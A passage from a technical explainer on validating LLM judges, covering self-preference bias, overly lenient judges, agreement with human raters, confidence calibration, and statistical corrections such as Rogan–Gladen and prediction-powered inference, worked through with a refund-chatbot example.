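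The main objection to such evidence is that a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this with a separate "gold" judgment of each answer's quality:

self-preference = judge's score for its own answers − gold score for the same answers.

A good answer then no longer counts as bias. But a judge that overrates everyone's answers would still look biased towards its own.

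Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control for this. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer, and find a third model whose answer is also worse. The judge compares each of the two poor answers with the same better one:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the third model's worse answer).

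Suppose the judge picks its own wrong refund reply over a correct one on 30 of 100 messages, and the third model's wrong reply on 27. The older method would report a bias of 30 points, but only 3 of those points come from the judge favouring its own reply. The other 27 come from its failure to recognise a wrong refund period.

The team applied this control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference those studies measured remained, but the results varied widely. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it picked another model's wrong answer. On news summaries, GPT-4 picked its own worse summary 18 points less often than another model's. The Qwen result rests on 50 questions, and most of the models are old.

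Two wrong answers may also differ in how convincing they are. When Roytburg and colleagues used only answers in which a third model made the same mistake as the judge, the results were similar but less precise. For open-ended tasks, other language models judged which answer was worse, so the control depends on those models being right.

Judges may also favour answers from other models by the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this by never showing judges their own answers, so any remaining preference is for the model family. A simpler check is to have judges from several families assess the same answers. In Zarei and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B both wrote and judged summaries, and it did not favour its own summaries more than the other judges favoured them.

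### Judges that accept almost everything

The four tests can miss a judge that approves nearly every answer, because such a judge is consistent and may have no preference for position, length or author. To find this fault, the developer needs answers known to be bad.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 judges on feedback about 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Experts had labelled almost 6,000 pieces of feedback from six language models as valid or invalid. Invalid feedback suggested a wrong correction or described code that wasn't in the student's program. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity).

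High overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The next table shows the results for 1,000 pieces of feedback, assuming a typical judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

| | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepts everything |
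|---|---|---|---|
| Valid feedback accepted, out of 925 | 888 | 775 | 925 |
| Invalid feedback caught, out of 75 | 19 | 40 | 0 |
| Right verdicts | 90.7% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Rejections that are right | 34% | 21% | – |

Accepting every suggestion gives the highest accuracy of the three, although it would pass every false one on to a student. Gemini catches twice as many bad suggestions as the typical judge, but about four in five of its rejections are mistakes.

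A majority vote helped only a little. When Jain and colleagues used the judges' verdicts to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, the largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 14.8 for the majority vote. The majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because feedback passed unless most of the judges objected. A minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The team needed expert labels to choose the threshold of four.

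These results come from one difficult task and from models released by mid-2025. Other judges, such as the one described earlier that rejected many accurate legal answers, err in the opposite direction. To check its own judge, the shop can take 100 correct refund replies and change the refund period in a copy of each. It can then count how many originals the judge passes and how many altered copies it fails.

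## Comparing a judge with human raters

The shop already knows which of its altered refund replies are wrong, but it has to find out how people would judge its chatbot's ordinary replies.

### Setting up the comparison

The raters should be the people whose verdicts the shop would otherwise rely on, such as staff who handle refunds. They need the same policy and facts as the judge. If staff can look up a delivery date that the judge isn't given, some disagreements will come from the missing date.

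At least three people should rate each case independently. With only one, the shop can't separate the judge's mistakes from that person's habits. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three people score each customer conversation and sent the ones they strongly disagreed on to a fourth, more senior rater. The shop should keep the original ratings even after someone settles a case, because they show how often people disagree.

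Raters must not see the judge's verdict. Someone who sees "pass" next to a plausible reply may accept it, and the shop would then partly be comparing the judge with itself. Raters also shouldn't know which version of the chatbot wrote a reply. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Before using it, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among people who expected a weaker one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the description made no difference to the quality of the work. This is only indirect evidence about showing raters a verdict, but it suggests that what people read beforehand can affect their ratings.

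A random sample of cases is the simplest choice, but it may contain few failures. Suppose the judge passes 940 of 1,000 replies and fails 60. A random sample of 100 would include about six fails, so the shop might instead have people rate 50 passes and 50 fails. If they agree with 48 of the passes and 40 of the fails, agreement in the sample is 88%. Passes are much more common in real use, so the estimate for all 1,000 replies is

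0.94 × 48/50 + 0.06 × 40/50 = 95%.

Expert ratings can be very expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. To save on ratings, its method has other language models score all the cases, then draws 20 random samples of them. People rate only the sample in which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them across all cases. The resulting estimates of the judge's agreement with people had 18.7% less error on average than estimates from ordinary random samples. The method works only if a sample that is typical of the judge's agreement with the models is also typical of its agreement with people. It also gives up the guarantee that errors average out over many samples.

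### Matching the statistic to the verdict

| Output | Statistic | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the judge and one other rater | Cohen's kappa | Whether the judge is too strict or too lenient |
| Labels or scores from several raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Which rater disagrees with the rest |
| Ordered scores | Rank correlation | A judge that scores everything too high |
| Scores with a fixed meaning | Mean difference | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |

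Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the chance agreement that, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) warns, can make raters seem to agree more than they do. It can also handle any number of raters, including raters who skip some cases. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled among the cases. For labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so that a 2 and a 5 disagree more than a 4 and a 5.

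Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a judge's 4 means the same as a person's 4. For example, if a judge scores each of five refund replies one point higher than people do, the order stays the same and rank correlation doesn't detect the difference.

| Reply | People's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
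| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation is 1, and the mean difference is +1. If the shop's pass mark is 4, people pass one reply and the judge passes three. Alpha, using squared differences, is 1 − 1/2.87 = 0.65. Kappa is −0.25, because the judge never gives the same score as people and would match them 20% of the time by chance. A report that gave only one of these numbers could make the judge look flawless or useless, but the shop could correct the error by subtracting one point from each of the judge's scores.

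Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores works only if the judge scores all work too high by the same amount. In Morabito and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored work that people had produced with a model. On a 5-point scale, its scores were 0.33 points above the human average for work done with GPT models and 0.15 points above for work done with Claude models. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

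### How well people agree with one another

A judge's correlation with people means little unless we also know how well people agree with each other. To check GPT-5's scores, Morabito and colleagues had three members of their lab rate 54 pieces of work for each of three tasks: recreating a target image, writing to an employer about a job, and inventing funny phrases to fit a set of letters. The raters knew the project's general aims but not GPT-5's scores or which model had helped with the work.

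| Task | Two human raters, average | GPT-5 and the average of three raters | A fourth human and the average of three, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Outreach messages | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

Averaged over the tasks, the first two columns are almost equal, at 0.298 and 0.301. Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But the two columns measure different things. The average of three raters is less noisy than a single rater, so it is easier to agree with. If the average correlation between two people is r, a fourth person of the same kind should have a correlation with the average of three of about

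√3 × r / √(1 + 2r),

which gives the last column. By this fairer standard, GPT-5 did slightly better than a person on images and about half as well on the two writing tasks. With 54 cases per task, the margins of error are wide. The true figure for outreach messages could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.42, so the sample can't show whether GPT-5 was as good as a fourth person or no better than chance.

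Low agreement among human raters doesn't justify poor performance by a judge. People can reasonably differ over what is funny, but if the shop's staff disagreed this much about refund replies, a vague policy would be the more likely cause.

### Cases with more than one defensible rating

One person can also find two ratings reasonable for the same case. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines what happens when such raters have to choose one. For the reply that promises 31 days when the policy allows refunds "within a month", the shop could ask many people which verdicts are reasonable, and ask the judge the same question many times.

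| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only "pass" is reasonable | 30% | 30% |
| Only "fail" is reasonable | 10% | 10% |
| Both are reasonable | 60% | 60% |
| **Choose "pass" if they must pick one** | **60%** | **30%** |

The judge interprets the case exactly as people do. In the last row, people who accept both verdicts choose between them at random, while the judge always chooses "fail". Their majority verdicts are therefore opposite, and an ordinary comparison would count the difference as an error by the judge.

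The forced choices don't contain enough information to recover the raters' underlying views. A 60% pass rate could also mean that 60% of people accept only "pass" and 40% accept only "fail". The paper proves that these views can be recovered only if the instructions specify which answer to give whenever several options fit, as with the "maybe" option mentioned earlier.

The paper's alternative is to have raters mark every option they consider reasonable. In the example, 90% of people mark "pass" and 70% mark "fail", and the judge marks them at the same rates. The paper calculates the mean squared difference between the human and judge rates, which is 0 here. Whoever uses the judge then decides how to treat outputs marked both "pass" and "fail". A moderation team might remove anything that a reader could reasonably call toxic, while the shop might allow a 31-day promise.

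Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the paper's method. In a toxicity example from an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first when raters could mark several options. These comparisons treat the ratings that allow several options as the truth, so they matter less to a team whose policy allows only one answer per case.

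### The alternative annotator test

These statistics don't show how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge represents a group of raters about as well as the group's own members do. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen cases.

1. Leave out one rater. For each case, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining raters, and how well the omitted rater agrees with them. For labels, this is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label.
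2. Calculate the share of cases on which the judge did at least as well as the omitted rater (ρ_judge), and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge (ρ_rater). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_rater − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The paper uses 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
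4. Repeat this for every rater, and adjust the significance threshold for having run several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it passes against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three members of the shop's staff label 100 replies, and the shop compares how well the judge and one of the three, Ana, each agree with her two colleagues. The judge agrees better on 10 replies, Ana agrees better on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so ρ_judge is 0.85 and ρ_rater is 0.90, a difference of 0.05 in Ana's favour with a standard error of 0.05. If the shop treats Ana as an expert and sets ε at 0.2, the difference is three standard errors below ε and the judge passes. If it sets ε at 0.1, the difference is one standard error below ε and the judge fails.

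A judge that passes may therefore still be worse than Ana, but by no more than the shop has agreed to tolerate. The allowance is largest for experts, whose time costs most, so the test is easiest to pass where a mistake may do the most damage. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to beat more of the raters when the stakes are high.

The test treats the raters' collective view as the best available guide to the truth. If all three staff members misread the policy in the same way, a judge that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. When raters disagree widely, a judge will rarely pass, however good it is, because there is no stable view to match.

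Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten data sets with six models from 2024 or earlier. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. No model passed on MT-Bench comparisons, although GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen rater 77% of the time. The MT-Bench sample had only about two raters per comparison, so leaving one out usually left only one person to compare against.

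Large labelling projects often divide cases among many people, and *AltRA-Test* is designed for this situation. It repeatedly resamples the cases, draws several human ratings for each one and replaces one of those ratings with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within the mixed groups is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human groups. About 100 cases were often enough. Models passed in roughly half of the real set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

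### Confidence that matches accuracy

A judge may pass such a test and still get many cases wrong. If it reports its confidence, the shop may be able to tell which ones. The judge's confidence is calibrated if verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To check this, the shop groups verdicts by stated confidence and compares each group with human labels.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
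|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 558 | 93% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

This judge is overconfident, mostly in the middle group. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts, is 4.7 percentage points. A small gap doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. The judge is right 82.3% of the time overall, so if it reported 82% confidence for every verdict, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help find the mistakes.

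A judge can also be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated within particular groups of comparisons. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 comparisons with 80% confidence in each and is right on 800. It is right on 350 of the 500 where it chose the longer answer, and on 450 of the 500 where it chose the shorter one. Its confidence is therefore 10 points too high in the first group and 10 points too low in the second.

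*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats position, length and family bias as errors of this kind and corrects them after the judge answers. Its method, CallM, uses the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. It learns where the confidence is too high or too low from comparisons with human verdicts. The correction can reverse a verdict. If the judge prefers the longer answer with 55% confidence and CallM lowers that to 45%, the shorter answer wins.

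The study tested CallM on five sets of comparisons with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. CallM reduced calibration error by a median of about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best of the other bias corrections reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. Most of those corrections don't learn from human labels, which gives CallM an advantage, but CallM also beat ordinary calibration methods that do. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Giving CallM explicit information about which answer came first, which was longer and which model family each came from reduced the errors further.

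The method needs many labels. The remaining position error was almost five times as large on the smallest data set, which had 709 comparisons, as on the largest, which had about 74,000. CallM also treats people's preferences as correct, so if people prefer padded answers, the corrected judge will predict that preference.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Calibrated confidence lets a developer decide which verdicts are worth checking. If p is the probability that a verdict is right, sending it to a person pays off when

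(1 − p) × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of a review.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs the shop $20 and a review costs $2. Staff should then check every verdict with less than a 90% chance of being right. In the table above, these are the 400 verdicts with a stated confidence of 80% or 60%, which include 135 of the judge's 177 mistakes. If staff always decide correctly, reviews and remaining mistakes cost $1,640 in total, compared with $2,000 for reviewing everything and $3,540 for reviewing nothing.

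The other 42 mistakes are among the verdicts that nobody checks. Earlier examples showed that a confident judge or a unanimous panel can be wrong. The shop should also have staff check a small random sample of confident verdicts, and recheck the calibration whenever it changes the judge.

Some kinds of judgment may need a person regardless of confidence. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on 242 conversations between customers and voice agents, which answer by speech. Half concerned retail orders and half telecom problems. These are some of the average telecom scores:

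| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions taken only after the customer confirmed | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Confirmations requested when needed | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Goal achieved after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Singh and colleagues recommend human review for safety and for recovery from errors, and automatic judging for most of the rest. On safety, the judges were far harsher than people, although the paper describes people as stricter. It defines a higher score as a safer agent, and the judges gave much lower scores. This reading fits the paper's explanation that the judges sometimes penalised an agent for not finishing the task when it had correctly passed a locked SIM card to a human colleague. Human review of the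 safety scores would therefore mainly remove false alarms.

For the retail conversations, the paper reports correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 between the judges' scores and human scores, and suggests that the judges mainly need rescaling. Both correlations are calculated from averages for ten measures, so they don't show whether a judge can tell a good conversation from a bad one. They also depend heavily on the number of recovery turns, which averages 2.5, while most of the other measures lie between 0 and 1. Without that measure, the correlations fall to 0.70 and 0.76.

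Recovery turns are hard for people to count too. In one telecom set-up, the three raters' average counts were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9, so a judge adjusted to match one rater would disagree with another. Singh and colleagues call for a clearer rubric for both people and judges. Human rating is also slow, taking about 24 to 36 minutes per conversation for each rater.

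## Correcting reported results for the judge's errors

Once people have labelled a sample of replies, the shop can use their labels to correct the judge's results. Suppose the judge passes 660 of the chatbot's 1,000 refund replies. A reported pass rate of 66% would count bad replies that the judge passed and leave out good ones that it failed.

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Let θ be the share of replies that deserve to pass. With "correct" as the positive class, let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the correct replies and a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so its expected pass rate is

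p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this becomes p = 0.6θ + 0.3.

| Replies that deserve to pass | Replies the judge passes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge overrates a poor chatbot and underrates a good one. It also shrinks every difference to 60% of its true size, so an improvement from 60% to 80% is measured as 66% to 78%. The raw rate is right only where wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out, at θ = (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 75% here. For the judge in the first section's refund table, that point is 80%, which is also the share of good replies in the table.

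Judging more replies doesn't remove the bias. With a million replies, the shop would have a very precise estimate of the wrong number.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after two researchers who proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1).

The hats mark estimates. The shop gets p̂ from the 1,000 test replies, and q̂₁ and q̂₀ from a calibration set, a separate sample that both people and the judge have labelled. With a pass rate of 0.66, the estimate is

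(0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60.

The denominator is Youden's J. If the judge is barely better than guessing, J is close to zero, and dividing by it turns small errors in the other numbers into large errors in the estimate. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge passed only 25% of the replies, when it would be expected to pass 30% if every reply were bad, the estimate would be −8%. Software usually reports a negative estimate as zero.

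*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a judge reported no defects in a batch of an AI agent's conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23. With "defective" as the positive class, p̂ was zero, so the corrected estimate could not be above zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate as

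Var(θ̂) ≈ [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/m₀ + θ̂² q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/m₁] / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of test replies, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct replies in the calibration set. With 1,000 test replies and 100 calibration replies of each kind, the terms in the square brackets are:

| Source of uncertainty | Value | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 1,000 test replies | 0.00022 | 25% |
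| Specificity, from 100 incorrect replies | 0.00034 | 38% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct replies | 0.00032 | 37% |

The variance terms add up to 0.00088. Dividing by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.0025, a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% margin of about 0.10. The corrected result is 60%, give or take 10 points. The uncorrected result looks more precise, at 66% give or take 3 points, but its interval doesn't contain the true rate of 60%.

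More test replies would reduce only the first term. Even with a million test replies, the margin would be 0.08. Doubling the calibration set would also bring it to about 0.08 and would require 200 more human labels.

For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to each group before computing the interval, so that a perfect score on a few cases doesn't imply a perfect judge. In 10,000 simulated evaluations with this judge's error rates, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel out.

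The formula assumes that the test cases are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen estimate to pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, with many pairs from each paper. It therefore resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, and took the middle 95% of the resulting estimates as the interval. The shop could resample customers in the same way if some of them sent many messages.

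The 200 human labels might be more useful without the judge. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen replies and found 60% correct, the margin of error would be 0.07, smaller than the 0.10 from the corrected judge. Assuming large samples and equal sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues found that if both are 0.9, the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats human labels alone only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are below about 0.85, it never does.

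### Dividing the labels

The second and third terms of the variance show where more labels would help. If most replies are correct, θ² is large and (1 − θ)² is small, so the shop needs to know the judge's sensitivity more precisely than its specificity. For accurate judges, Lee and colleagues suggest

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p̂ − 1) × √[(1 − q̂₀)/(1 − q̂₁)].

For the shop, this is 0.89, so an almost even split is fine. If the chatbot improved until 90% of its replies were correct, the judge would pass 84%, and the rule would give about 50 incorrect and 150 correct replies. The margin would then be 0.084, compared with 0.097 for an even split. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 replies of each kind to get rough error rates.

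The shop doesn't know which replies are correct until people label them, so it can't select them by correctness. Selecting them by the judge's verdict instead distorts the error rates unless the sample is weighted. In the previous section's sample of 50 passes and 50 fails, people agreed with 48 of the passes and 40 of the fails. Without weighting, this gives a sensitivity of 48/58 = 0.83 and a specificity of 40/42 = 0.95. But the judge had passed 940 of the 1,000 replies, not half of them. After weighting the sample to match, sensitivity is 0.99 and specificity is only 0.56.

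### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's pass rate is from people's on the calibration set, and subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the test set:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ(judge's labelⱼ − human labelⱼ),

where a pass counts as 1, a fail counts as 0, and m is the size of the calibration set. Suppose the shop draws 200 calibration replies at random. People pass 120 of them (60%) and the judge passes 132 (66%), so the judge is 6 points too generous. Subtracting 6 points from its 66% on the test replies gives 60%.

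An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only as far as it helps:

θ̂ = human pass rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the calibration set).

If the judge passes a larger share of the test replies than of the calibration replies, the test replies are probably a little better, and the estimate goes up. The software chooses the weight λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, by contrast, becomes very unstable with such a judge.

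These are the margins for the shop's judge, with the same 200 random labels and 1,000 test replies:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.099 |
| Human labels only | 0.068 |
| PPI | 0.065 |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.53) | 0.056 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing, if the samples are large and the calibration cases are a random subset. It also proves that, under these conditions, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest possible variance for yes-or-no labels.

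The team tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and about 40 to 50 human votes per pair of models were used for calibration. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them nearly useless because a win rate can only range from 0 to 1. The intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide for PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. In several cases, the interval computed from the judge's uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

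PPI++ did best in this test, but the judges may have added nothing to the human votes. The usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from that many human votes alone. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts contained little information about people's votes.

### When the calibration set differs from the test set

PPI can give a wrong estimate if the calibration set has a different share of correct replies from the test set. Suppose the shop reuses its 100 correct and 100 incorrect replies. The judge passes 90 + 30 = 120 of them, or 60%, while people pass 50%. PPI would subtract this 10-point difference from 66% and report 56%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 60%, because the mix of correct and incorrect replies doesn't affect the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

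Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with the same judge. The true pass rate was 50% on the test set and varied from 25% to 75% on the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, by 10 points at the extremes. This exception matters because developers often build a calibration set once and keep using it as their model improves. The plain-language summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* for ICML 2026 calls the PPI approach "often, though not always, more reliable".

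Rogan–Gladen is safe only if the judge has the same error rates on both sets. If the test replies are longer, or their mistakes are harder to spot, sensitivity and specificity may change. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers and correcting each group before combining them. It would be safer for the shop to label a new random sample of the test replies, which suits either method, so it could use PPI++ and get the smaller margin.

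### Comparing two models

A developer who compares two models could save labels by estimating the judge's error rates on one and using them for both. The corrected difference is then

θ̂_B − θ̂_A = (p̂_B − p̂_A) / J.

Suppose versions A and B of the shop's chatbot both get 60% of replies right, but B's mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge's specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. The judge passes 66% of A's replies and 74% of B's. Dividing B's 8-point lead by A's J of 0.6 increases it to 13 points, even though the two versions are equally accurate.

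Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case that was much worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, received each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right one. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For shared calibration, the labels came only from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were already in use and Gemma were a possible replacement.

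The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
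| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that ruled out a tie. When the judge was Gemma 4 31B instead of Mistral Large, the correction put Gemma 21.8 points behind. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the calibration set couldn't reveal this difference because it contained only Qwen's answers. The correction then divided the misleading raw gap by Qwen's J of 0.38, which made the gap more than two and a half times as large.

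Some of the judge's apparent errors may have been reasonable. The answer key showed only whether a model chose the right letter, so if Gemma reached it through poor reasoning, a judge that rejected the answer for that reason would be marked wrong. The shared correction's error still counts, because the correction is supposed to recover the answer key's result even when the judge disagrees with the key.

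With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, PPI++ identified the right leader in biology but overstated the size of Gemma's lead. The method is unbiased over many random splits, so the overstatement may be partly due to this particular split of the questions.

Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set. In biology, J was 0.29 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero, which is a clear warning against sharing. In mathematics the interval included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost equal. Shared calibration can therefore be unsafe even when the models pass the check. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing saves much less labeling.

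According to Fiedler, reports should state whether the models shared a calibration set and give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals. If J is low or differs between models, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better result.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on what any correction can achieve. The proof has three steps:

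1. No unbiased method that uses only the human labels and the judge's yes-or-no verdicts has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ.
2. With PPI++, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.
3. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² is at most 0.5. Each label is then worth at most two, so the judge saves at most half of them.

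The third step makes sense because, as in the refund table, a judge that passes everything is right as often as the model it judges. If a real judge is right no more often than that, its verdicts unsurprisingly add little.

The shop's judge can become less useful as the chatbot improves, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. When 60% of replies are correct, the judge is right on 82% of all replies, so the limit doesn't apply. Its ρ² is 0.39, and 200 human labels are worth at most 325. When 90% are correct, the judge is right on 88%, and the limit applies. Its ρ² falls to 0.24, and 200 labels are worth at most 264.

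Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest share of labels that a judge could save on real data. On MMLU, it was less than half except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was less than half for all six models. These models are now old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

Judges can save more labels when checking an answer is much easier than writing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI rises from two to four. A judge with the refund policy in its prompt might manage this, but a judge of difficult medical advice might not. The limit applies only to estimating an average, so a judge that saves few labels may still be useful for finding individual replies that staff should read.

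In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to support a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using for this purpose if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By the formula above, each label is worth at most 1.67 labels when ρ² is 0.4 and at most 1.25 when it is 0.2. The ρ² of the shop's judge is between the two cut-offs at both levels of chatbot quality.

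### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

With few human labels, the estimated error rates can be far off by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce this problem with constrained maximum likelihood. They choose the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, while keeping the error rates within a range that the calibration set makes plausible.

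Shen and colleagues treat failure as the positive class. Suppose the shop's judge catches 56 of the 80 bad replies in a calibration set, a sensitivity of 70%. The method would consider only sensitivities between about 64% and 75%. Without such ranges, maximum likelihood has the same variance as PPI++ in large samples. The ranges reduce the variance further, but they bias the estimate if they exclude the true value. With the team's default setting, they exclude it about a quarter of the time.

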